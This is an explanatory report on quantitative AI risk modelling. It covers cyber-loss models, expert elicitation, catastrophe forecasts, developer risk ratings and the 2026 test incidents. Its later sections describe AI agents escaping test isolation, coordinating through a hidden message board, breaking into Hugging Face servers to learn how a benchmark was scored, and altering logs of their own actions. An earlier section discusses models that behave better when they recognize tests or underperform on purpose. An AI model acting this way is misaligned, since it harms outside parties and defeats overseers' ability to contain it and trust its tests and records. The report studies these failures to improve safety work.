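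Parulekar and Liu instead approached the rare output in stages. At each stage they kept the activations closest to producing it, made varied copies of them, and measured the share that passed the next threshold. If a tenth pass at each of nine stages, the estimated probability is one in a billion. Analysts multiply conditional probabilities in the same way for accident scenarios. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method did better than recombination on two of three models and about as well on the third. When they penalized underestimates heavily, recombination could do better because it erred on the high side.

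These experiments used models with only one, two or four layers of calculation, far smaller than commercial models, and the rare event was a single word or word fragment. Because the true probabilities were known, researchers could tell which estimates were wrong. Nobody knows the true probability that a large model will take a long series of harmful actions, and even deciding which actions count as harmful may require judgement.

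### Tests that a model can recognize

All these estimates assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Unlike plutonium, a language model may detect clues that a situation is artificial, such as oddly tidy files at a fictional company or an unusually convenient chance to do harm. If the model behaves better when such clues are present, its test record will make it look safer than it is.

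Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 test scenarios. By the rule of three, its rate of harmful behaviour is below about 0.3 percent. If it recognized 900 of the scenarios as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to 3 percent. This is a common-cause failure of the tests, and running thousands more scenarios with the same telltale features would not help because the model could recognize them all.

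Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by building scenarios from records of real use. They can also look for signs in its written reasoning or activations that it suspects a test, though it might recognize one without leaving a visible sign. Research on rare outputs may offer another method. A model that hides harmful tendencies during tests would probably misjudge a few situations, and a good enough estimate of its rare behaviour might reveal these mistakes before any tester saw one. This would not work if the model never misjudged the kinds of situation included in the estimate. Many current tests are much simpler. Jones and colleagues, for example, used multiple-choice questions to test for power-seeking, and they caution that a model's answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

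Warhead designers can check their simulations against results from 1,030 full-scale tests, many of which used designs related to the weapons now in service. AI testers have no comparable record of disasters, or of failed attempts to cause them, to show how test scores relate to real harm. AI models also change much faster than warheads. Scientists have spent two decades revising their estimates of how long the same pits will last. Hong and colleagues published their trial six months after it ended, and developers had already released newer models by then.

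A warhead works only if every essential part works, so one clear failure in a part is strong evidence that the weapon would not work. Failure at one step in an AI test is weaker evidence that a whole attempt to cause harm would fail, because a person can repeat the step, switch to another model or hire someone who knows how to do it. Analysts who turn test scores into probabilities of harm therefore have to estimate how often people would find a way around a failed step.

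## Quantified risk models for frontier AI

A model's score on a set of hacking exercises is the share it completes, but a company deciding whether to release the model needs to know how much damage people could do with it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability score is only an input to a risk model, which should estimate the likelihood and amount of harm. Most developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) instead set capability thresholds, adding specified safeguards if a model passes a given test. This approach does not measure how large the risk was beforehand or how much of it the safeguards removed.

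### Six steps from a test score to a loss

In December 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, published a method for filling this gap. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) develops the method using cyberattacks, where the harm is mostly financial and some records exist.

The analysts first choose scenarios by combining kinds of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 combinations for cyberattacks. They drop the implausible ones and keep those that are common or that AI seems likely to affect. This favours familiar attacks over new ones, which they think is acceptable for forecasts of about a year.

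The second step is to divide each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × loss per success.

An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage succeeds, so its probability of success is the product of the stages' conditional probabilities. Smaller stages are easier to estimate and to match with a test. But a detailed model will leave out some routes to the same result, whereas a specialist answering a broad question can allow for many of them.

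Third, the analysts use past cases, police reports and industry surveys to estimate a baseline, which is the loss when attackers get no real help from AI. A specialist then reviews the estimate. To test whether this review works, the SaferAI team falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending all twelve to a reviewer, who objected to all three false ones. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer.

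In the fourth step, they assign a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to each quantity and rank the tasks by difficulty. Then they ask specialists how likely an attacker using an AI model is to get through a given stage if a particular task is the hardest the model can reliably solve. They use the answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty to draw a curve from test score to probability. The curve is based entirely on expert judgement, because no experiment links test scores to these probabilities.

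In the last step, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible losses. Each repetition uses only one expert's answers, so a pessimist's estimates are not mixed with an optimist's.

### An invented example

Suppose criminals try to defraud small firms. They must gain a firm's trust, avoid suspicion and collect the money. The figures below are invented.

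| Input | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 150 | 3 | 50% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 19% |
| Probability of gaining trust | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 19% |
| Probability of avoiding suspicion | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 8% |
| Probability of collecting the money | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| Loss per success | $100,000 | $110,000 | 1.1 | 4% |
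| Expected loss per year | $4 million | $35.6 million | 8.9 | 100% |

AI raises the number of attempts a year from 1,000 to 4,500 and their success rate from 4 percent to 7.2 percent. The loss rises almost ninefold, although no single input more than triples. Because the inputs are multiplied together, each one's share of the increase is the logarithm of its multiple divided by the logarithm of the total multiple, and by this measure the number of attackers accounts for half.

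A different input can contribute most of the uncertainty. Suppose experts agree that AI would bring the number of attackers to between 100 and 200, but think the average loss per success could be from $40,000 to $1 million. Varying the number of attackers moves the estimated total loss between $24 million and $48 million, while varying the loss per success moves it between $13 million and $324 million. Better data on the loss per success would therefore improve this estimate most, even though AI hardly changes that input.

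The SaferAI team does not ask experts about AI's effect on stages with a baseline success probability of 85 percent or more, because these stages have little room to improve. For example, a stage that already succeeds nine times in ten can become at most 11 percent more likely to succeed.

### Nine models of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. In one scenario, criminals use ransomware to lock the data of small and medium-sized firms and demand payment. Its baseline assumes ten criminal groups that each attempt 200 attacks a year, succeed 6.4 percent of the time and cause about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these figures gives $102 million of damage a year.

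The team compared part of its loss estimate with outside data. The ten groups in its model, about 100 people in total, would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people it believes do such work collected ransoms at the same rate, the total would be $600 million. Chainalysis, a firm that tracks cryptocurrency, reported $813 million for 2024. The figures agree reasonably well, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled loss. The comparison does not cover the rest, which is the cost of recovery.

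The researchers considered 24 cyber benchmarks and used two. Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws that outsiders had reported for a reward. Converting an actual model's results into a point on the experts' curve requires a rough approximation. On BountyBench, the best system available to the team had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and no others. It had actually missed 12 of those 14 and found three much harder ones.

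The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked only on the ransomware scenario for smaller firms, because even that required each expert to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then join a discussion and a second round. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model answer in the roles of five specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

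In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the AI models of autumn 2025 than without AI. The estimated loss from email fraud by amateurs rose most. None of the four main quantities was the largest contributor to the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest. If AI could solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks, the estimates would be considerably higher still.

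The estimated loss fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. When a baseline has a long tail of high values, cutting off the tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. At least part of the fall therefore comes from how the simulated experts express uncertainty rather than from AI's effect on attackers.

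The table shows the simulated experts' 5th and 95th percentiles for ransomware against smaller firms.

| Quantity | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Probability of success | 0.4% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $1.8 million | 7 |
| Yearly loss, AI of autumn 2025 | $9 million | $1.7 billion | 200 |
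| Yearly loss, AI that solves the hardest tasks | $30 million | $2.9 billion | 96 |

Based on the simulated experts' estimates, the most likely yearly loss with the AI of autumn 2025 is $103 million, almost exactly the baseline figure. The uplift that Murray and colleagues report is in the average, which a minority of very high values pulls up.

The human experts estimated a much larger effect of AI on the total than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times larger, and their ranges were wider. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 15 percent of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, those totals are too low. But the human experts were only nine volunteers, and some of their answers were odd. One gave a value a third of the baseline, as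 if AI would hinder criminals, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks.

### Long lists of hazards and invented disasters

Nine detailed scenarios do not add up to the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, as the SaferAI team acknowledges. In April 2025 Wisakanto and colleagues had proposed a broader search in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. As Murray and colleagues describe it, analysts begin with what an AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. They use this to list hazards systematically and trace how each could lead to harm. The probability of a harmful scenario is then

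P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability) × P(harm | misuse).

Analysts assign likelihood to broad bands rather than exact figures, then use a ten-level risk matrix to combine it with severity, which runs from marginal harm to global catastrophe. This method covers more kinds of harm than the SaferAI method, but in less detail. Murray and his co-authors object that the number of scenarios may be overwhelming. Broad bands suit weak evidence, but errors in the three probabilities still multiply.

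Both methods need a list of scenarios. *Dark Speculation*, a November 2025 paper, starts from the premise that nobody can yet write a complete list, because many possible AI disasters have never happened and nobody has thought of them. It proposes that one group write detailed stories of catastrophes, including what caused each one and what might have stopped it. Insurance underwriters would then estimate each story's probability and cost, and decision-makers would combine these estimates into an overall distribution of losses. The writers and underwriters would work independently, and the process would repeat as new stories arrived.

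This makes finding scenarios a separate job, which should make the set of scenarios more complete. The probabilities are harder to trust, because underwriters normally set prices from past claims and here they would have almost none. Vivid detail also tends to make a story seem more likely, even though each added detail makes that exact sequence of events less likely. An underwriter would need to price all the similar disasters that a story represents.

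### Forecasting catastrophe directly

Forecasts of AI catastrophe usually rely on people's expectations rather than test scores. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), an influential early forecast by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, broke the question into stages to estimate the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

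| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand strategy | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some flawed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
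| This goes so far that humanity as a whole loses power | 40% |
| The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

Critics object that long chains like this push the total probability down. People hesitate to give probabilities close to one, and they often forget to assume the earlier premises when they judge a later one. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Small errors in the same direction compound, so adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises the total from 5 to 12 percent.

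The usual reply is that multiplication is correct if the conditional probabilities are, and that splitting the argument lets readers see which premise they reject. Forecasters can also check for the bias by estimating the final outcome directly, or by listing everything that would have to go right for humanity to stay in control. A long list of these conditions pushes the estimated risk up instead of down. If the two lists give very different answers, the format is affecting the result.

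Recent forecasts more often estimate how an AI capability would change the probability of a specific disaster. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4 percent if the models also had stronger safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened. Most of the specialists expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but one model already had. Their estimate of the risk given that capability may still be sound, but their error about timing is a reason to treat it with caution.

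GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* did something similar for malicious programs that spread by themselves between computers. When respondents assumed that a particular AI capability for such attacks was widely available in 2026, their median probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI stresses that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary.

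A well-known older comparison of extinction forecasts comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The epidemic and worm figures do not help settle this eightfold difference, because they concern much smaller disasters that people would cause deliberately.

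### Whether the benchmarks measure the right thing

Several experts in the ransomware study doubted that the test tasks were very relevant to the stages they were judging. The clearest case was ransom negotiation, which the team had matched with Cybench because some Cybench tasks involve encryption. A model that excels at such tasks may be no better at bargaining. The team writes that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the modellers say that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their approach. They are adding richer evidence, such as simulated networks and records of how models work through a task.

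Newer models make the difficulty worse. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that publicly available AI agents have made hard exercises accessible to people who could not complete them with 2025 chatbots. When models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, they reach the end of the experts' curve, and the analysts need a harder test and a new round of estimates.

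Analysts could ask experts to estimate the total harm directly if experts must supply the link between benchmark scores and harm anyway. The experts could then use everything they know about a model, including evidence that no benchmark captures. But the modellers argue that a single total hides why experts disagree. Two experts may both expect losses to triple, one because AI attracts new criminals and the other because it makes existing ones more successful, and these two problems call for different defences.

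The reply justifies building the model, but it does not show that the model's total is more accurate than a direct answer. Analysts could test this by collecting both and later comparing them with recorded losses. Until then, a large gap between the two would be a reason to look for a missing route or a misunderstood question.

### Risks without a baseline

Comparing the risk with and without AI works for fraud and ransomware, which existed long before criminals had AI. It fails when an AI system escapes human control, because that risk is zero without AI, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. The same problem arises if AI lets amateurs attack a kind of target they have never attacked before. Analysts then have to estimate the number of attempts without a baseline like the 200 a year in the ransomware model.

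Murray and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline, but they expect their method to apply because such a scenario also has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. The method could probably help organize a loss-of-control scenario and show which safeguards it depends on. But its probabilities would lack the case records that support the cyber models, so they would be closer in kind to Carlsmith's figures than to the ransomware estimate.

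Loss-of-control models would also depend heavily on accurate test results. If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, or testers fail to bring out its full ability, every estimate that uses the score is too low for the same reason. The SaferAI team expects this common cause to outweigh all other sources of uncertainty once analysts include it.

### False precision

Murray and colleagues warn that their results, such as the loss of $102 million, are illustrative, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. The US regulator treated WASH-1400 in a similar way, letting its staff use the study's methods after it stopped trusting the total. The ranking of risks also needs care, because the way the simulated experts express uncertainty helped make two of the nine scenarios look safer with AI.

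The printed ranges cover only parameter uncertainty, so they leave out the effects of several simplifications in the model's structure.

| Simplification | Likely effect on the estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Defenders do not improve in response to AI | Too high |
| Attackers get full use of the AI, with no working safeguards | Too high |
| Attacks happen only by the routes in the model | Too low |
| The number of attackers does not depend on the chance of success | Too low if success attracts more of them |
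| Experts estimate averages without a separate model of rare, enormous losses | Too low |

The team gives reasons for some of these simplifications. It expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and it notes that people still get around the safeguards on leading models. RAND, by contrast, notes that tests of attack alone leave out the help AI gives defenders. The third simplification is the easiest to correct. Models of this type normally include a "leak" term, the probability that the harm happens by some unlisted route, similar to Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. The team set it to zero to keep the first version simple.

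The modellers argue for publishing numbers because a forecast of a tenfold rise is much easier to prove wrong than a forecast of "significant" harm. They plan to register predictions before new uplift trials and compare them with the results. Their ransomware model also predicts that once AI can solve the hardest BountyBench tasks, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and lock data. They expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. Attributing it to AI would be harder because AI models, criminals and defences all change at the same time.

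## AI developers' risk reports and the incidents of 2026

SaferAI's cyber risk models estimate a yearly loss in dollars, but AI companies deciding whether to release a model mostly rely on test results and a written judgement that the risk is acceptable. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into outside computer systems while their developers were testing them, and the companies then changed some of their judgements and tests.

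### From a threshold to a verdict

A developer first tests whether it can rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it can't, it adds safeguards such as classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), restricts who may use the model, or keeps it in-house. Finally, its staff write a judgement about the remaining risk.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a typical case. The two are versions of one model, with stricter and looser safeguards respectively. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released Fable 5.1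 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

The tests produce many numbers, but there is no formula for reaching a verdict from them. In one test, a version of the model without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons to distrust the test, but we still don't know whether the model has crossed the threshold.

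A verdict also depends on the safeguards being switched on wherever people can use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an access route that stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it.

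### What the frameworks leave to words

Companies describe their procedures in documents called frontier safety frameworks, which now have some legal force. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, although what counts as a violation is unclear.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent.

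| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks, including models of how harm could occur | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding how much is acceptable | 17% | 39% |

Taken together, the companies' best practices score lowest on the last part, which is the closest to numerical risk. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state the largest risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25 percent on this requirement. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

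Most of the assessors work for SaferAI, and their criteria follow a framework that three of them helped propose, so companies lose marks for not using SaferAI's approach. The scores also measure what companies promise in the documents, which may be more or less than what they do. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept risk to an acceptable level if it never states that level.

### How "very low" became "low"

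Anthropic also rates alignment risk, the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. The first rating appeared in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and the wording of the ratings later changed several times.

| Date | Subject | Alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
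| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Judged by comparison with Fable 5, rated very low |
| August 2026 | Risk report covering several models | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

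Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no new worrying tendencies. This comparison saves work, but any mistake in the rating of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

Three weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its general rating to "low". The September system card repeats this rating and attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web quotes the August report as saying that Anthropic's arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". In Ord and his colleagues' terms, Anthropic kept its argument but raised its estimate of the chance that the argument was flawed.

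The summary of the September card attaches no probability to "very low" or "low", so the estimated risk could have doubled or risen a hundredfold. The two terms are also easy to confuse. The summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card said "low" where the detailed section said "very low", until Anthropic corrected it on 25 June. A reader who had seen only the uncorrected summary would have noticed no change in August.

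The August report covered events up to 15 July, before Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, though its rating reflected those disclosures. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a one-month gap would have been fine a year earlier but was now quite long.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, the highest cyber level in its framework. On 1 September, it rated Astra as Critical. The first statement resembles an upper bound, since the tests had failed to show that the model lacked Critical-level cyber ability, while the second is a finding that the model has it. A cautious developer would apply the same safeguards in both cases, so the change should matter less in practice than the wording suggests.

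### The break-in at Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models, including an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards used in its products to measure the models' full ability, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The models ran as agents, working through long tasks with software tools. OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and, in these tests, from one another.

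The agents found a way to leave messages for each other through a software service they all used. They also exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet, where they found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own programs on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI says the break-in did not affect its own customers' data.

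METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of the 700 recognized in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but joined anyway, partly because they expected the results to help the other agents.

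The motive seems to have been a better test score. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents found a way of cheating that worked for every task within four hours. But they had read a description of the test online and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each answer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

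The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the test did not make this check, so it would have accepted the answers the agents already had. The attack could not have improved their scores. A risk model that assumes attackers act only when they have something to gain would have missed this attack.

The message board also made the group far more capable than its members. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack needs three discoveries and each agent has a one-in-100 chance of making each of them. One agent alone has a one-in-a-million chance of completing the attack. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that any of them succeeds is about one in 830. If they share what they find, each discovery has to be made only once. The chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is

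1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰ > 99.999%,

so the attack is almost certain to succeed. Real agents are copies of a few models and probably overlook the same things, which would lower this figure. Even so, tests of one agent at a time could greatly understate what a group can do.

Some agents also altered the records of their own actions. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different logs or periods. If agents can change the records of a test, the records are weaker evidence for any verdict based on them.

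METR acknowledges that its investigation had limits. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not run the main model, and they relied on AI systems to read most of the transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the published report. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies.

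### Warnings before the attack

The break-in followed two months of smaller failures. In a nuclear plant, analysts would have treated several of them as precursors.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training had reached the internet, and around this time a team noticed them exchanging messages | The leaders who handled the July failure were unaware of the message board's significance |
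| 27 June | A security alert was traced to agents in the ExploitGym test | Staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Investigators found that agents had taken control of the shared software service | OpenAI shut the service down, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert pointed to unusual use of login credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

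The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face had announced it by 19 July. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response.

The response on 5 July shows a common difficulty in learning from near misses. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used, but the agents were still working on tasks they could not solve, still shared a service and still had no product safeguards. Within days they found a different flaw. Fixing one flaw does little when the system keeps searching for others. For the same reason, the bioterrorism assessment needed to allow for attackers who adapt.

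### The incidents at Anthropic

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to an error in a test environment run by another company. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet but were connected to it. Anthropic had deliberately removed the cyber safeguards for the test, as OpenAI had for its own.

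In an assessment of the same incidents, Anthropic adds that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did not have to break out, so the incidents are stronger evidence of a mistake in containment than of a model's willingness to attack real targets. A model that mistakes a real system for part of a test may also do more harm than it otherwise would, which complicates the usual concern that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test.

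The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. It had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. The three sets of incidents have different causes. OpenAI's agents defeated the barriers around them, Anthropic's tests lacked barriers because of an error, and the Institute deliberately allowed internet access. Better network isolation would help with the first two but not the third.

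### What earlier risk reports covered

The earlier reports covered parts of what happened. Bowman and his colleagues assessed deployed models, so an unreleased prototype like the one that led the Hugging Face attack would have been outside their scope. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 dealt with the risk that a model used heavily by powerful organizations, for example to write critical code, might use its access to manipulate decisions or exploit security flaws. That risk includes the kind of action seen in July, but the report describes a model abusing access it was given for its work, whereas in the incidents developers had asked the models to practise attacks, and the attacks reached real systems.

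The reports address containment. The February report lists internal monitoring and security controls among its safeguards. A broader risk report that Anthropic published the same month describes how the company monitors everyday internal use, its programming tool and proposed code changes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview states that some of its conclusions cover only failures like those already seen in that model, not all future alignment risks. Anthropic made this clarification three days after publication.

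OpenAI's documents show more clearly what its precautions left out. It had anticipated unauthorized network access and built controls against it, but it let agents reach a shared service that they could use to bypass those controls. It had also monitored models' written reasoning for some time, mainly when its staff used models for programming. It monitored training and tests less, although the agents there had fewer safeguards. OpenAI now advises organizations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack by a group of agents needs continuous human direction. It also warns that assessing weaknesses one at a time can hide the ways an attacker might combine them, the same lesson reactor analysts learned about safeguards that shared a cable or a fuel tank.

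These gaps are partly a matter of scope. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. Such a list would not have been enough here, because the test was the initiating event and nobody was misusing the models.

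### What the companies changed

OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also delayed its main reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

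OpenAI then changed how it runs tests. It now requires high-risk programs to run inside stricter virtual machines with two independent layers of network isolation. It is extending automated monitors to all work in which a model can use tools, and serious alerts go to staff on duty at any hour. OpenAI expects the staff to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It also plans to assess unreleased models throughout training, instead of concentrating on those it is about to release.

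OpenAI offers some evidence that these measures would have worked. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in its products made agents at least 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside their task.

Both results come from tests designed after the incident by people who knew what to look for. NASA's risk models also looked much better once analysts knew how the Shuttle had failed. If a hundredfold reduction applied equally to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would remain, and one agent is enough to make a discovery and pass it on.

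### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Stelling and colleagues list three common kinds of argument for AI. A developer can argue that a model cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could do it, or that the model is unlikely to try.

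Requiring the argument before training would close a gap that the incidents exposed. OpenAI's agents first exchanged messages and reached the internet in May, during training, when no release decision was due. But there is no finished model to test before a run begins, so an argument that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe would have to rely on forecasts from earlier models. An argument about the model's intentions would be weaker still. Evidence about safeguards is easier to collect in advance because engineers can attack the containment with existing models, though containment that withstands those attacks might still fail against a more capable model.

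Critics object that the developers would be judging themselves. A company that has spent heavily preparing a training run has a strong incentive to find its own argument convincing. Stelling and colleagues found little to counter this incentive. The median company scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

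Developers have better access to the evidence than anyone else, and outsiders often cannot judge a safety case without their help, so it matters how much access and independence outside reviewers get. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report in 2025, and in 2026 it signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents over eight weeks. The agreement covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. These terms are better than those METR had at OpenAI, but they still required Anthropic's consent.

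METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies. While writing about the Hugging Face attack, it worried that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators. This worry influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. A regulator with a legal right to the records could be candid without risking future access. The Lewis group had a similar advantage when it reviewed WASH-1400, because the regulator that published the study had asked for the review.
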